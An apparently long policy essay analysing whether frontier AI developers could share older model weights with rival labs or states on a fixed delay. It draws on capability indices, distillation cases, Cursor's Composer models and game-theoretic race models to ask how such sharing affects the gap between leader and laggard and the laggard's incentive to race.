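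If the whole frontier doubled its pace, from 14 to 28 points a year, the gap under a 12-month delay would grow from 14 points to 28 over the next year. After six months it would be 21 points, because half of the delay would fall in the fast period. The recipient would have some warning, but each model it received that year would be further behind the frontier than the last.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, read METR's figures as evidence that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of them now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. Their group, the AI Futures Project, also supplied the 18 months in Gan's model through its earlier work, so the forecast and the model are not independent.

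There are several reasons to be less sure. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The speed-up is hard to see from outside, too. The commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could make a case for one step up, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks that the unreleased models rule this out. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

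In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes that benchmark trends carry over to real work at all. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's AI completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. METR also found weaknesses in models' judgment in its November tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

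A second acceleration is therefore plausible but not established, and it may be confined to work that a computer can check. If so, a fixed delay would keep the gap roughly steady on tasks that need judgment but let it widen in programming and perhaps hacking. A wider gap in hacking would be a particular concern for the recipient, because hacking is among the abilities it has most reason to fear.

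### Schedules that follow the pace

To keep the gap fixed, the parties have to let the delay vary. The simplest way is to set the delay as a number of model generations, so that it shortens when generations come faster. This would hold the gap constant if each generation brought the same improvement.

In practice, some generations improve capability much more than others. On Epoch AI's index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added 24 points, while the step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added 2.4. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, though the difference is well within the margin of error. A two-generation delay could mean a gap of nearly 50 points or of less than 5, depending on which steps count as generations under the contract. The sharer also has a reason to call its releases refinements, because each new generation obliges it to give away an older model.

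Alternatively, the parties could tie release to a measured capability gap instead of a fixed delay. The sharer might promise to hand over each model once its newest one scores 14 points higher on an agreed index. At today's pace, that means a delay of about twelve months. If the pace doubled, the delay would fall to about six months without any new negotiation. This limits the gap directly, but it makes the agreement depend on an index that keeps changing.

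In January 2026, METR revised its test suite by adding tasks, removing others and correcting several time estimates. The revision widened the measured gap between GPT-5 and an early version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. GPT-5's time horizon was about 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks (138 minutes against 5.4) and 61 times as long on the new ones (214 minutes against 3.5). The revision alone could have triggered an obligation under a contract that set the gap as a ratio of time horizons.

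The measurements are also imprecise. METR measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 170 to 729 minutes. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. On Epoch's index, the 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is six points wide, which is about five months of progress, and Epoch AI notes that a model's score can shift when new results for other models come in. The parties could freeze the test at signing to avoid revisions, but the best models would soon answer nearly everything on it and the measured gap would shrink towards zero.

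Being bound by a measured gap would reverse a developer's usual incentive to have its newest model score well. The sharer would want a low score, or would not submit the model for testing. A neutral tester with access to the sharer's internal models could prevent some of this, but the recipient would have to trust results it can't check. Infobae reports that Anthropic justified its redactions of METR's study as removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A rival that receives shared models is one of those developers, so it would presumably see the redacted version too.

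The parties could also keep a delay set in months and agree in advance to shorten it on fixed dates as progress speeds up, say to twelve months in 2027 and six in 2028. That avoids any dispute over measurement, but it requires a forecast of the acceleration, and a wrong forecast would hurt one side. If the pace stayed at 14 points a year, a six-month delay would cut the gap to 7 points, and the sharer would have given up half of its guaranteed lead even though progress hadn't sped up.

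A conditional rule seems better. It would halve the delay whenever progress over the last six months was twice as fast as over the six months before. This test is crude, so an error of a few points would matter less. Gan reaches a similar view about inspections during a pause. A rival that cheats can catch up faster as computing power grows, so requiring inspectors to detect cheating within a year is adequate at first but too slow later. One of his suggestions is a standard that changes with the date.

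Shorter delays create their own problems. In Gan's takeoff, holding the gap at 0.10 at month 18 means the recipient gets a model ten days after the leader trains it. No outside evaluator could test a model for dangerous abilities with much confidence in that time, and the leader would give up nearly all of its lead when that lead was worth the most.

A conditional rule also reacts late, because it can only respond to acceleration after it happens. In the same scenario, the leader gains about 0.10 in the first six months and 0.20 in the next six. The condition is therefore met around month 12, and the delay falls from six months to three. By month 18, the recipient has the leader's model from month 15, and the gap is 0.51, about five times the gap at month 6.

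## What can a recipient build with an older model?

A recipient can shorten the lag by improving the model it is given. If its improvements are worth m months of the leader's progress, then

effective lag = L − m

With a delay of twelve months and improvements worth three, the recipient is nine months behind.

A recipient with good models of its own benefits directly only if the sharing delay minus the months of progress it adds (L − m) is shorter than its existing lag. Chinese labs trail by about seven months, so they would have to add more than five months of progress to a year-old American model for it to beat their own best models. If they fell short, they could still use the old model for training data, design ideas or help with research.

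### What weights add to access over a connection

Being able to query a model is enough to distill it, even on a large scale. Toner (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used over 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. According to ChinaTalk, about 13 million of those exchanges were MiniMax's and focused on programming, and Alibaba later ran a campaign of 151 million exchanges.

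A lab that has a model's weights can run it without an account, so nobody can ban the lab or limit how much data it generates. The lab can also read the model's full reasoning, which American labs now hide from customers. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls step-by-step reasoning the most expensive capability to build and the one where American labs have the clearest lead. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent, so the advantage of having the weights over having customer access is growing.

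A holder of the weights can also see the exact probability the model gives to every possible next word, and a second model trained on those probabilities learns more than one trained only on the chosen words. Most importantly, the holder can keep training the model itself.

Distillers can query the leader's current model, while an offer with a twelve-month delay gives them only last year's. As long as Chinese labs can collect answers from the newest models, older weights add fairly little to their training data. The weights would add much more if American labs stopped others from distilling their models.

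The files also show a model's architecture, meaning its size and how its parts fit together, but not how the developer trained it. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Stanford computer scientist James Landay warns that users of open-weight models "might not know what's in there". Much of the skill in training lies in details that leave no obvious trace. When the American software company Cursor trained a model starting from someone else's weights, one faster but less exact way of dividing numbers made training collapse after about a hundred steps. A lab that has only the finished weights would have to discover such details for itself.

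A year after release, many of the leader's methods have spread anyway. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several labs also followed OpenAI with reasoning models. Knowing that something is possible may be enough to make rivals pursue it seriously.

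Finally, the recipient avoids the cost of initial training. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, compares the largest training runs of 2025. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10^25 that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. A Chinese lab that received Grok 4's weights would get a model it might not be able to afford to train. The saving is smaller than the ratio suggests, though, because later developers can often reach the same ability with much less computing power.

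### What developers have gained from other people's weights

In the best-documented case, a US company built on a Chinese model, the reverse of the proposed offer. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company turned Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot with about a trillion parameters, into a programming model. Cursor first trained it further on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The tasks imitated real sessions in Cursor's product.

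| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Closed models with similar scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own) | 36.0 | 61.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2), GPT-5.4 (63.9) |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | GPT-5.2 (60.5) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 (73.8) |

These scores give a rough value for m. On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored well below Claude Opus 4.5, which was four months old when Composer 2 came out in March 2026. Composer 2 beat Opus 4.6, which was about a month old. Further training was therefore worth at least three months on that test. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 was about level with a three-month-old model, so the gain may have been only a month or two. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 was still about four months behind. Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 on that test is 73.0, which would mean there was almost no gain.

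The largest gain came on a test that Cursor built from its own engineers' tasks. Cursor reasonably argues that public tests are a poor guide to real programming, but it had also trained the model for the kind of work in its own test. It reports no comparable gains outside programming. A recipient with one urgent purpose, such as hacking, could perhaps cut its lag in that area by several months while remaining L months behind in everything else.

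Cursor then built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, although Moonshot had published Kimi K2.6 by then. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 percent on a newer version of CursorBench, against 59.2 for GPT-5.5 and 61.6 for Claude Opus 4.7 at their default settings. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. So m can keep growing for a while on one set of weights, if the recipient keeps paying for training.

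Building on an older model can still be expensive. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's free Kimi K2.5, and says that 85 percent of Composer 2.5's computing power went into additional training. If the other 15 percent is what Moonshot had already used to train Kimi K2.5, Cursor used more than five times as much as Moonshot. The free model saved Cursor time and a difficult first stage of training, but only a small part of the computing cost. Cursor is training its next model, which is much larger, from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computing power in total.

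Cursor also had help that a rival state might not get. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through another company, Fireworks AI, as part of an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor did its further training on some of Nvidia's newest chips, which American export rules are meant to keep from Chinese labs.

There is less evidence that Chinese labs build on American weights. DeepSeek built the full R1 on its own V3 model. Luong lists Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 as R1's bases, but that is true only of the smaller versions, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, into which DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning. DeepSeek thus used Llama to put abilities it had developed elsewhere into models that were cheaper to run, but it did not use Llama to reach the frontier.

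Luong also counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. The count shows how easy it is to adapt published weights, but not how many of the derivatives are better than the originals.

### Which improvements survive the next delivery?

When a newer model arrives, some of the recipient's work on the old one is wasted. Tuning changes the numbers in one model, and the recipient can't simply copy those changes into a different one. It can, however, reuse its training methods, data and practice tasks.

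Suppose a recipient improves a twelve-month-old model by the equivalent of three months of progress. One month comes from better methods and data, and two come from a long tuning run. If the recipient can quickly apply the same methods and data to the next model it receives, it will soon have a model eleven months behind, but it must pay for another tuning run to get back to nine. Over several deliveries, the gains from methods and data can accumulate, while the gains from tuning require a new run each time.

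Cursor's training recipe seems to work on more than one developer's weights. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company used the Composer 2 recipe again for Composer 2.5. It had also tried the first stage, extra training on code, on a much smaller Qwen model. Three copies got different amounts of this training and then the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also did better after reinforcement learning.

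A reusable method can still lose its value if the leader has found it too. If the recipient discovers how to make a 2026 model better at long programming tasks, the leader may well have used something similar in its 2027 model. If so, the discovery adds nothing once the recipient gets the 2027 model, because the improvement is already in the weights. Only improvements that the leader missed or didn't want permanently reduce the effective lag.

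A recipient's best option is probably to train the older model on private data. Luong argues that Chinese companies are collecting specialized factory and robot data that American developers can't easily match. A Chinese recipient could train each shared model on this data and benefit every time, though mostly in manufacturing rather than AI research.

### How a shared model changes the pace of catching up

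Gan, whose model of an accelerating leader produced the widening gaps under a fixed delay, also models the follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. In the notation used for the leader, with F for the leader's capability and F_B for the follower's, the equation is

dF_B/dt = a × e^(gt) × e^(rF_B) + δ × (F − F_B)

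The first term is the follower's own research, which grows as the follower gets more computing power and as its models get better at helping with that research. The constant a is 0.0016. The second term is diffusion, which closes a share δ of the gap each month. Gan sets δ at 10.6 percent. Diffusion stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

At the start, the leader is at 0 and the follower is at −0.058, the level the leader had reached six months earlier. The follower gains 0.0014 a month from its own research and 0.0062 from diffusion, so diffusion accounts for 81 percent of its progress.

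In Gan's model, if the leader halts, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch up. Each month the follower learns about a tenth of what is left to learn, so it gains less each time and towards the end depends on its own slow research. If the leader kept going, the follower would reach today's frontier in about six months, because it would have more to learn from.

A simpler version, with constant research speed a, shows where the ratio comes from. After a halt the gap G shrinks at the rate a + δG. Starting from a gap G₀, it reaches zero after

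T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Let u be the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. The raw lead is the time the follower would take to close the gap at its initial speed, or G₀/(a + δG₀). The catch-up time divided by the raw lead is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u. Catch-up takes twice as long as the raw lead when u is about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at the halt. The full model, in which research accelerates, gives 81 percent.

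Nobody has measured that share. Gan took the six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated how much diffusion they imply. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply 94 percent and an eight-month lead 58 percent.

Gan's figures also imply a very weak follower, whose own research produces only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would, a disadvantage of nearly 60 to 1. He also tests stronger followers that are still six months behind, and uses his square-root rule for the returns to computing power to convert their research speeds into similar ratios.

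| Leader's advantage in computing power | Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| About 58 to 1 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| About 14 to 1 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| About 6 to 1 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 2 to 1 | None | 6.0 months |

The Institute for Progress's estimate of a 16-fold American advantage is close to the second row. The AI Futures Project's fivefold estimate is close to the third row, even though the same group supplied the twelve-month target. Unless Chinese labs get much less research out of each chip, 81 percent is probably too high and twelve months is probably too long.

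Gan does not model the transfer of weights, but his equation can represent it as a rise in F_B to the level the leader had L months earlier, if that is higher than the follower's own level. If the follower is six months behind, a twelve-month-old model changes nothing. A three-month-old model raises the follower's level from −0.058 to −0.033 and cuts the gap by 44 percent.

The shared model makes the follower's own research about 6 percent faster. But the follower now has less to learn from the leader, so diffusion falls by 44 percent and the follower's total speed drops by about a third. If the leader then halts, the follower catches up in about nine months. Sharing the model therefore halves the raw lead but shortens the catch-up time by only a quarter. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion would add 2.9 months to the catch-up time, so better security at the leader's labs could roughly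 offset the effect of sharing.

If the leader keeps advancing instead, a shared model loses value as it ages. Suppose the recipient gets a three-month-old model every three months. If it added nothing, it would be three months behind on each delivery day and six months behind just before the next. With the recipient's own research and diffusion included, its effective lag grows from three months to only about 4.2 months in the first quarter.

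The equation probably overestimates how much receiving a model slows the follower's learning, because it uses one number for both the quality of the follower's models and how much its researchers know. A lab that receives a better model hasn't learned how the leader made it, so its researchers still have as much to learn from papers, departing staff and the leader's newer products. Diffusion would therefore fall by less than 44 percent, and the follower would catch up in less than nine months.

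### Older models as research workers

A recipient could also use a shared model for AI research, having it write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. A delay of a few months may matter most for this use. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. With a six-month delay, a rival would have received the February model in August. If the rival had used it as Anthropic did in February, AI would have led under 1 percent of the rival's research, compared with 26 percent of Anthropic's.

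The comparison is rough because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised the work described as "led." The increase also came partly from better tools and from staff learning how to delegate, so a rival with good tools might get more out of the February model than Anthropic did at the time.

The 26 percent figure also does not measure speed. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly, the other 74 percent would still take as long as before, so the whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work it does not lead. But people can still slow down the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code is now the bottleneck at Anthropic.

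Judgment seems to have improved more gradually. gentic.news summarizes a test in which Anthropic compared its models' choice of the next step in a research session with the choice a person had made. The best model chose better than the person 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. A long project requires many such choices, and errors accumulate, so a modest improvement in each choice may determine whether anyone trusts the model to run the project. An older model could therefore give advice nearly as good as the newest model's but be much worse at running a project.

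Gan's simulations support the same conclusion. One rule he tests makes the leader do its research with a model from a fixed number of months earlier. This rule slows development mostly late in the takeoff, when models a few months apart differ most.

A model shared after a delay would still help its recipient. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent guessed that Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, multiplied their output by about four. People tend to overestimate such effects, but even half of that would be valuable to a rival that received the same model in the spring of 2027. The rival would do research much faster than before, though the leader would by then be using a better model.

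### Computing power

A lab that uses a shared model for research needs chips to run the model and more chips for the experiments the model generates. It also needs chips to serve customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had exceeded its capacity. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by Krywko, says Chinese labs talk about their shortage of computing power "all the time". Cloud companies abroad can ease the shortage by hosting a published model for customers, but that does not give the lab private computing power for its research.

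The gap in spending suggests that the shortage will last. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Bank of America forecast a Chinese total of up to $98 billion, still less than a third of the American one. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls on chip exports, calls computing power the most important ingredient for developing frontier models.

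In Gan's equations, a shared model does little to make up for a shortage of computing power. A lab with one-sixteenth of the leader's computing power works at a quarter of the leader's speed, even if both use the same model. To match the leader's speed, it would need a model 0.6 points ahead of the leader's on Gan's index, where the whole takeoff covers only 1 point, but a fixed-lag offer supplies only models that are behind the leader's.

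## Would a guaranteed second place reduce a rival's reason to race?

A rival does its own AI research both to get useful technology and for a chance to reach a decisive breakthrough first. Shared older models can replace much of that technology, but a rival that waits for them will never be first. A guaranteed second place would therefore do more to reduce a rival's reason to race if the rival cares more about the technology than about being first.

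Stafford and Trager model this choice in the paper where they suggested trading older research for restraint. The latest version listed by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which hosts the paper, is a July 2022 draft marked as preliminary, so the results may not be final.

### A deal in which the laggard stops

The game has two players and runs in periods. Each player has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts G discoveries ahead. Each period has three steps:

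1. Each player decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A player that does research may make one discovery. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that hurts both players.
3. The player with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

Any discovery that advances the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the game. The winner then gains τ in every later period, and the loser loses κ.

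Ordinary discoveries pay too. Each is worth α a period. The leader keeps all of that while it alone has the discovery, and the players split it once both do. If the leader has A₁ discoveries and the laggard A₂, their incomes per period are

leader: (α/2) × A₂ + α × (A₁ − A₂)

laggard: (α/2) × A₂

Sharing one more discovery therefore costs the leader α/2 in every later period, and the laggard gains the same amount.

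Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays at G. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the deal ends for good and both players race. The laggard gets technology without having to develop it, and the leader is certain to win. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader tests anything new.

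### Why the gap can be too small or too large

Stafford and Trager use the term "hopeless laggard effect" for the intuitive idea that a laggard gives up once it is far enough behind. They find that this holds only if ordinary discoveries are worth little. If they are worth more, the laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is, because the discoveries alone justify the effort. A deal may then be possible only when the gap is moderate, which they call the Goldilocks effect. The laggard must be close enough to worry the leader, but not so close that it would rather try to win than accept a deal.

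The leader's side of this resembles an argument made after DeepSeek released its R1 model. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued that China's progress made collaboration the rational American response.

In Stafford and Trager's numerical example, a player that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery each period, and each frontier discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. Each player doing research causes an expected 0.25 of damage per period to both sides. The other values are α = 0.9, τ = 1 and κ = 4, and players value a payoff 5 percent less for each period they wait. Stafford and Trager find that the deal holds only at a gap of 2. Working through their rules shows by how much:

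| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the deal over racing | Leader's gain from sharing over breaking the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |

Over the whole game, the technology the laggard receives is worth about 35 to it. Losing the final race reduces its payoff by about 34.5, and the leader's failures reduce it by another 2.8, so its total payoff from the deal is −2.4. The laggard would accept the deal if it were two discoveries behind, where racing is worth −4.7, but would refuse if it were only one behind, where racing is worth +1.7.

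After each new discovery, the leader decides whether to share an older one. Sharing avoids a race but costs the leader 8.55 in future income. At a gap of 3, the laggard is so unlikely to win that the leader would rather keep the older discovery and race.

The value of ordinary discoveries, α, determines which effect applies. With the other numbers unchanged, a distant laggard quits without any deal if α is below about 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.5, the laggard keeps racing, but the leader is willing to share however far ahead it is, because the laggard's accidents would harm the leader more than sharing does. Above 0.5, a leader that gets far enough ahead stops sharing.

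Perhaps the paper's most surprising result is that raising the stakes of the breakthrough can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty κ from 4 to 1, the laggard would concede at any gap, but the leader would never share because it had less to fear from a race.

### Why sharing can work where money fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out. Stafford and Trager find some cases where this works and sharing doesn't, and others where the reverse is true. If the leader pays but keeps its discoveries to itself, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to bother racing. The leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will quit the deal while it still has a chance of winning, and a leader that foresees the laggard quitting will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the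 deal fails from the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

Sharing avoids this because the gap stays the same, so the laggard can always resume racing with the chance it had at the start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging an AI agreement by how much the first side to quit would improve its chance of winning. By that test the sharing deal has a weakness, because the laggard in the numerical example can raise its chance from zero to 24 percent at any time by quitting. This gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the deal, but it also means the leader always has to stay prepared for the laggard to quit.

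The argument depends on what the leader shares. In the theoretical model, the leader shares discoveries, which the laggard can build on. A laggard would learn much less from an AI model's weights, so if it closed its laboratories and relied on shared weights, it would gradually lose the ability to resume racing. Stafford and Trager mention remote access as another form of compensation, but that would preserve even less of the laggard's threat to resume.

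The leader in the model never shares the breakthrough itself. The game ends once the leader wins, so the laggard can't punish it for keeping the last discovery. The laggard agrees to lose permanently in exchange for receiving technology until then.

A true fixed-lag offer would give the rival more, because the rival would eventually get the breakthrough too. In the numerical example, losing forever reduces the laggard's payoff by 76 from the moment of the breakthrough. If the leader shared the breakthrough four periods later and that ended the loss, the reduction would be only 14. But the leader would then enjoy its prize for just four periods, so it would do better to race from the start. With a delay of 35 periods, both sides would prefer the deal even at a gap of 1, where the original deal fails. The model's periods have no calendar length, so 35 is not a recommendation. These results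 assume that the leader keeps its promise after it has won, when it has the least reason to.

### Offers with and without conditions

The laggard in this model stops its research because it would otherwise lose the deliveries. Many versions of fixed-lag sharing would require nothing in return, and a public release can hardly have conditions, since everyone gets the AI model.

The same numbers show what an unconditional offer would do. Suppose the leader always keeps the laggard within two discoveries, whatever the laggard does.

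| Laggard two discoveries behind | No offer | Unconditional offer |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if it stops research | −37.4 | −2.4 |
| Payoff if it keeps racing | −4.7 | 8.2 |
| Gain from racing | 32.7 | 10.6 |
| Chance of winning if it races | 24% | 36% |

The offer cuts the laggard's gain from racing by about two-thirds, to 10.6, which is still well above zero. The laggard would take the technology and keep racing, with a better chance of winning than before. The leader's payoff would fall by nearly half, from 24.9 to 13.2. Most of the laggard's remaining incentive comes from the prize. If the breakthrough brought neither gain nor loss, the laggard's gain from racing under the offer would be only about 1.3.

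An unconditional offer could therefore reduce the pressure on a rival without ending the race. A real rival might cut its budget or spend more time on safety tests. The laggard in Stafford and Trager's model can't make such partial changes, because it either does research or doesn't.

A conditional offer can stop the research, but the leader must know whether the laggard is cheating. Stafford and Trager test a version in which the laggard can do research in secret and only an accident exposes it. For some parameter values, the laggard would cheat, so the leader never agrees to the deal. The leader still agrees if the breakthrough is probably many periods away, or if failures are likely or costly enough to deter the laggard.

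The paper also tests the opposite case, in which the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries. The leader then shares one discovery every K periods, which is close to a release calendar. This can work, but it always has some chance of collapse, because an unlucky leader may have nothing left to share and the laggard can't tell that from cheating.

A conditional offer also has to leave the lagging country better off than it would be without the offer. If China, now about seven months behind, stopped its own frontier research in return for American models on a twelve-month delay, it would fall five months further behind. Only a shorter delay or some other benefit could make that trade attractive.

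### Licensing and patent races

Companies sometimes make a similar trade. The economist Nancy Gallini argued in 1984 that a company may license its technology to a potential competitor so that the competitor has less reason to develop its own, possibly better, version. The company gives up part of its market to avoid losing more of it. This makes sense when the competitor wants a product to sell, but a license would do less to discourage a competitor that wanted to be first to a patent, because only one company can get the patent.

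Laggards in a patent race may also give up even if no one offers them a license. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, trace this idea to work by Fudenberg and others in 1983 and by Harris and Vickers in 1985 and 1987. If only the winner gets paid, a company with little chance of overtaking may prefer to save its money. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, competitors also try harder as the gap between them narrows. An unconditional offer could therefore backfire, because it might bring a laggard that was about to quit close enough to compete for the prize again.

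In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, being behind does not discourage the follower. Two AI companies each choose how fast to advance, and they share a risk of disaster once the leader gets ahead of what safety research can handle. In the equilibrium with restraint, the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then waits. The follower races until it catches up, and then both pause. The follower never holds back, because development costs nothing in this model and the follower's progress adds no risk until it passes the leader. Real followers pay heavily for computing power, so they have more reason to slow down. But where this model applies, a rival in second place would use its position to catch up.

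Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the racing comes from the prize. He uses the 18-month takeoff from his other paper, now with three competing labs. Under a common rule on research spending, the labs would take 69 months. Most of the difference comes from the contest to be first. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace.

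Gan notes that real releases come with a lag, so labs still compete for the prize. In his contest, arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning, but a late lab can still win. With the sensitivity to arrival time he uses, a lab that arrived twelve months after its only rival would have a 29 percent chance, and one that arrived six months after would have a 39 percent chance. A guaranteed second place is worth a good deal in a market like that, but far less in one where the first lab to arrive can shut out everyone else.

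Gan chose the sensitivity to make the labs in his scenario put half their computing power into research, so these odds describe that scenario and are not a measurement.

### Does a closer laggard take more risks?

A laggard that stays in the race can still choose how careful to be. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), another preliminary paper, models two states that want to be first to use a dangerous technology. Each state can use the technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. A more powerful version gives the state using it a better chance of winning but also makes a disaster that harms both states more likely.

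If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to win even by cutting corners, the laggard waits, and helping it catch up would increase the danger. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it will gamble, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up and those neck and neck have no need to cheat, but a runner slightly behind may see a shortcut as the only way to win.

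Fixed-lag sharing is designed to keep the laggard behind, but not hopelessly so. Between hostile states, an intermediate delay might keep the laggard at the distance where it is most tempted to gamble. The temptation might be weaker with a very short delay, which would bring the laggard nearly level, or a very long one, which might leave it with no realistic chance. Which delays count as intermediate depends on quantities that nobody has measured for AI.

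In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public information lowers the risk unless the race is highly decisive. A sharing schedule would give the recipient better information by letting it examine what the leader had built a year earlier. But in a decisive race, learning that the leader was only slightly ahead could make the recipient more reckless.

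The shared models could also be dangerous themselves. Stafford and Trager assume that technology the leader has already tested carries no risk of failure for the laggard. Gan, who models a leading and a following country, instead assumes that the follower becomes a source of catastrophic risk once its AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and that only the follower's own safety knowledge reduces that risk. If Gan is right, sharing an older model could make the follower dangerous sooner unless the leader also shared what it had learned about controlling the risk.

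### The nuclear treaty as a precedent

Many states have accepted a permanent second place before. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a Non-Proliferation Treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. States without the bomb objected to a lasting division between haves and have-nots. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of them could build one within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967 and added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. The UN General Assembly approved the revised treaty in June 1968.

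Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers made concessions because some states were close to building a bomb, and most other states signed because they were not too close and wanted help with nuclear energy. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the exchange of nuclear technology helped persuade states to give up the bomb. Dane Swango argues that the United States was not committed to helping members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it ratified the treaty, and that it shared nuclear technology with some states outside it. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of technology was still essential to winning over the states that gave up the bomb. They also cite studies that find civilian assistance makes a state more likely to seek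 nuclear weapons. One of these, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons program less likely.

The precedent is weaker for AI in at least three ways. First, a power station differs from a bomb, although the technologies overlap, and inspectors can look for signs that a state is moving from one to the other. But an older frontier model is an earlier version of the technology the laggard is supposed to stop pursuing. Second, the bomb already existed in 1968, so no signatory was giving up a chance to be first. Third, many signatories relied on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Stafford and Trager concede that, when giving up a technology, such states will take risks that a major power would not.

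### Would China accept second place?

China is a major power with no stronger ally to protect it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Their argument is about a slowdown, but it applies equally to a deal that fixes the gap between the two countries.

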